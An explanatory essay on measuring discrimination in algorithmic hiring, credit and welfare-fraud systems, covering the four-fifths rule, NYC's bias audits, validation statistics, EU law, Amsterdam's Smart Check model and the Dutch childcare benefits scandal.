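| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The defendant shows a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means | often |
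| Alternatives | The worker shows that the employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The court considers less discriminatory means to the same aim, as part of the justification | yes, to compare how well they work |

The first step resembles demographic parity, but a gap in selection rates does not decide the case. The employer can still win by showing that the practice picks better workers, which usually requires measuring who the better workers are.

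### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 four US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the best-known rule of thumb for the first step. It uses the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. In the earlier hiring example, the ratio is 30% ÷ 60% = 0.5, so the model that copied the managers would fail this test, although it passed equalized odds.

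The ratio is a crude measure because it ignores sample size. If a firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance alone often produces such a gap. If it hires 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, well above the threshold, but chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. The Guidelines allow for both cases by letting agencies consider sample size and statistical significance. The result also depends on whether one compares hiring rates or rejection rates. With hiring rates of 95% and 80%, the ratio is 0.84 and the firm passes, even though it rejects one group four times as often as the other.

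EU law has no such threshold. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice considered a rule that employees needed two years' service to get compensation for dismissal. Among men, 77.4% met the requirement, compared with 68.9% of women, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this did not appear to be a considerably smaller share of women. In other cases it has relied on common sense instead of figures. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call this approach "contextual equality". They think the flexibility is deliberate and mostly desirable, but that it has produced contradictory tests and uneven protection across Europe.

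They propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic for the first step. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike on some relevant factor. At the imaginary bank, Group B makes up 58% of refused applicants and 38% of approved ones. In the version where income accounts for the whole gap, Group B makes up 25% of both refused and approved applicants with high incomes, and 67% of both among those with low incomes. A judge would see both results, which can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid, and decide whether income is a good enough reason for the gap.

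### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires impact ratios for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

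Many tools give each candidate a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 40% ÷ 60% = 0.67. If the firm interviews only the ten highest-scoring candidates, and nine of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 1% ÷ 9% = 0.11. The published ratio would be calculated correctly but would not show most of the gap in interviews, which is the gap that matters to applicants.

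The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone bring a Title VII claim. The audit also doesn't cover whether the tool finds good workers.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the responsible city department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Illinois took a different approach by amending its Human Rights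 Act. Since January 2026, the act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice that they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

### Validation and the criterion problem

An employer whose test has an adverse impact has to justify the test, and the Uniform Guidelines describe three ways to do so. Content validity means the test is a representative sample of the job, like a typing test for a typist. Construct validity means it measures a trait that matters for the job. Criterion-related validity means scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important parts of people's work. "Criterion" here means the measure of job performance, not a fairness criterion.

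Content validity doesn't require performance labels, but it suits few modern screening tools, since a score computed from the wording of a résumé isn't a sample of anyone's work. The makers of these tools mostly have to rely on correlations between scores and a measure of job performance, which is often a supervisor's rating. Industrial psychologists have worried for about a century that such measures are incomplete or biased, which they call the criterion problem. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The employer had asked supervisors to compare workers in pairs and pick the better one, and the Court objected that nobody could tell what the supervisors had meant by "better".

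Biased ratings can make a worthless test look valid. Suppose 200 employees come equally from two groups that perform equally well, and that within each group test scores have nothing to do with performance. Group 1 scores 10 points higher on average, and prejudiced supervisors rate its members 1 point higher. Each group's average is then 5 points and half a rating point away from the overall averages. If the standard deviation within each group is 10 points for scores and 1 point for ratings, the correlation across all employees is

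r = (5 × 0.5) ÷ √[(10² + 5²) × (1² + 0.5²)] = 0.2

With 200 people, a correlation of 0.2 is statistically significant at the 5% level, which is generally enough to show a relationship under the Guidelines. An analyst who looked at each group separately would find no correlation and catch the mistake. That check fails if supervisors give higher ratings for a certain manner of speaking that also raises test scores, because scores and ratings would then rise together within each group.

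The Guidelines also include a fairness check that relies on labels. If one group scores lower on a test but does not do worse on the measure of job performance, using the test may be unfair. If that measure is supervisors' ratings and supervisors mark the group down, the lower test scores will look deserved.

Ratings also exist only for the people the firm hired, which is the selective labels problem again. Personnel psychologists have a correction for it. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants, then

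correlation among those hired = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With r at 0.5 and u at 0.5, the firm observes a correlation of only 0.28. It can work backwards from 0.28 to 0.5, provided it hired on the scores and the same straight-line relationship holds among the people it rejected. A second correction adjusts for inconsistent ratings by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, an observed correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.4 ÷ √0.64 = 0.5. This corrects only for random error. Supervisors who share a prejudice will agree with each other, which makes their ratings look more reliable and the correction smaller.

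### Who loses when nobody has the labels

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It mainly argues that employers who fear liability for a gap will make decisions based on race to avoid one. The office cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better in a promotion exam. The department had to either keep the results and face a disparate impact claim or discard them because of the candidates' race. The office also objects to the paperwork, since the Guidelines class 34 elements of a criterion-related study as essential.

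The worry about incentives is partly justified. A small firm that can't afford a validation study, or has no trustworthy measure of performance, can protect itself by equalizing selection rates. It would then adopt demographic parity because the labels are missing, whether or not parity suits the job.

On the Justice Department's reading, missing labels would count against the worker rather than the employer, as they do under the Guidelines. The opinion treats selection procedures as presumptively job related, so an employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and would hardly need labels. A worker would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, and could not win if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". Effectiveness is nearly always debatable when nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed,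 and the worker has even less data than the employer.

That reading has not changed the statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretive part of the Guidelines, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the withdrawal was near. The federal personnel office, OPM, had already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules in July but kept the requirement that employment practices be job related. After a withdrawal, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims, and employers will still have to justify their practices. The National Law Review notes that employers will lose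 the officially approved method of doing so, though courts may still find it persuasive. Former agency leaders have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them. The data must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Providers have to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A company that used medical costs as a label for illness would have to write that assumption down, where a regulator could question it. The Act does not prescribe a fairness criterion or a threshold.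 These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most such systems, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will read "free of errors".

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Public bodies that look for fraud have labels mostly for people whom somebody already suspected. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. The city gave journalists its code and ran tests for them on real outcomes, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. Most such systems get less scrutiny. Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency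 had never audited its own model for bias.

The labels came from past investigations and recorded whether a case was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. The first model treated citizens and non-citizens as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
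| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the measure in the third row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

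This criterion, the false positive share, is unusual, but it suits a fraud office because the city can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags. It is the product of the first two rows (34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%). The false positive rate in the last row also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were in order. However, the false positive share ignores how many innocent people a group contains. If the model wrongly flags 10 people in each of two groups of 100, the share is 10% in both. But if 50 people in the first group and 80 in the second have done nothing wrong, an innocent person's risk of being flagged is 20% in the first group and 12.5% in the second.

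The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. The developers then reweighted the training cases so that positive cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one, with the reverse for negative cases. For example, if 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in the other have positive labels, weights of 0.83 and 1.25 make the positive cases in each group count as 50. This weighting makes the groups look more alike in the training data. That is reasonable if the recorded difference comes from past caseworkers' suspicions, but less so if the difference is real. The city had no independent evidence of which was true.

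The correction almost removed the gap on the earlier applications. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But when the city used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, the bias appeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

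Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra investigations, since a cut-off chosen on data full of suspicious cases will be too low for ordinary applicants, but it could not fully explain the reversal. The city's pilot figures also included, for each group, the number of applications that warranted investigation but were not flagged by the model. The journalists do not mention a random sample or explain how the city found these missed cases, so it is unclear how complete the counts are. During the pilot, the model completely replaced the old procedure, so the city could no longer compare the two. Sending a few hundred randomly chosen applications through the old procedure would have made a comparison possible.

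### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud over the course of a decade, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In the administration's risk model, not being a Dutch citizen could raise an applicant's score. An auditor who took its fraud findings as the truth would have counted many innocent parents as correct predictions.

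The Dutch Data Protection Authority found discrimination without settling who had committed fraud, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* explains. A higher score made an official more likely to examine an application by hand, and the authority treated this extra scrutiny as a disadvantage in itself. It then pointed to a less discriminatory risk factor, which would have combined nationality with lawful residence, because this combination is closer to what determines entitlement to the benefit. Neither step required a random sample or an error rate. The argument works because a needless check harms people whatever its result, and because the rules on entitlement were written down. The same argument would be harder to make about a model that predicts something less well defined, such as good work.

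When information is missing, courts and equality bodies can also require the party accused of discrimination to supply it. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that the face recognition in her university's exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. She had no means of auditing the software, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held in an interim judgment that her experience, together with research showing that such software works less well on darker faces, was enough to presume indirect discrimination. The university then had to prove that it had not broken the law.

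### The law and decision trees

Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and their co-authors argue in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that no decision tree can stand in for the law. They write that a developer who wants to know what value a fairness metric must have for a system to be legal will usually hear some version of "it depends".

Whether unequal treatment or an unequal outcome counts as discrimination depends on questions that courts answer inconsistently. EU law prohibits discrimination by race and sex, but not by income, in the sale of goods and services. Because pregnancy is inseparable from sex, a rule that targets it counts as direct sex discrimination, which is almost impossible to justify. But a lender's extra identity check for people born outside the EU did not count as direct discrimination by ethnic origin. The same gap can also matter in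 one case and not in another. An austerity measure that cut large pensions affected more men than women, but an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought this mainly reflected men's higher earnings and was not a disadvantage that the law should correct.

Weerts and colleagues also warn about the justification step. They discuss a recruitment tool that Amazon developed but says it never used. The tool penalized signs that an applicant was a woman because it had learned from the résumés of a mostly male workforce. An employer might defend such a tool by citing its accuracy on test data. But if past hiring decisions are a biased measure of who is good at the job, that accuracy is weak evidence that the tool works. A court that accepted this defense would let the biased labels justify the disparity they had caused, a problem similar to the one raised against bias preserving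 criteria.

A defender of the Fairness Compass can reply that it recommends what to measure and does not declare anything lawful. It also makes designers write down their reasons, which can help a court decide whether a measure was necessary. Wachter and colleagues doubt that fairness can be automated at all, but their work also supports this defence, because without a fixed procedure developers can pick whichever metric makes their system look best. They want courts and companies to share a procedure for gathering evidence while judges stay free to interpret it, and a published decision tree could serve that purpose.

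This is a good answer to the charge that decision trees are presented as a replacement for judges, but it doesn't address another flaw in the Compass. Each path ends in one family of criteria, while a discrimination case usually needs both selection rates, to show the disadvantage, and some measure of performance, to justify it. A firm that reports a legal duty to reduce inequality is sent straight to the independence family, before any question about its labels. It would then have evidence for the first step of a lawsuit, showing disadvantage, but none for the second, justifying it. The designers could fix this by recommending selection rates to every user and then asking what evidence, if any, could justify a gap.
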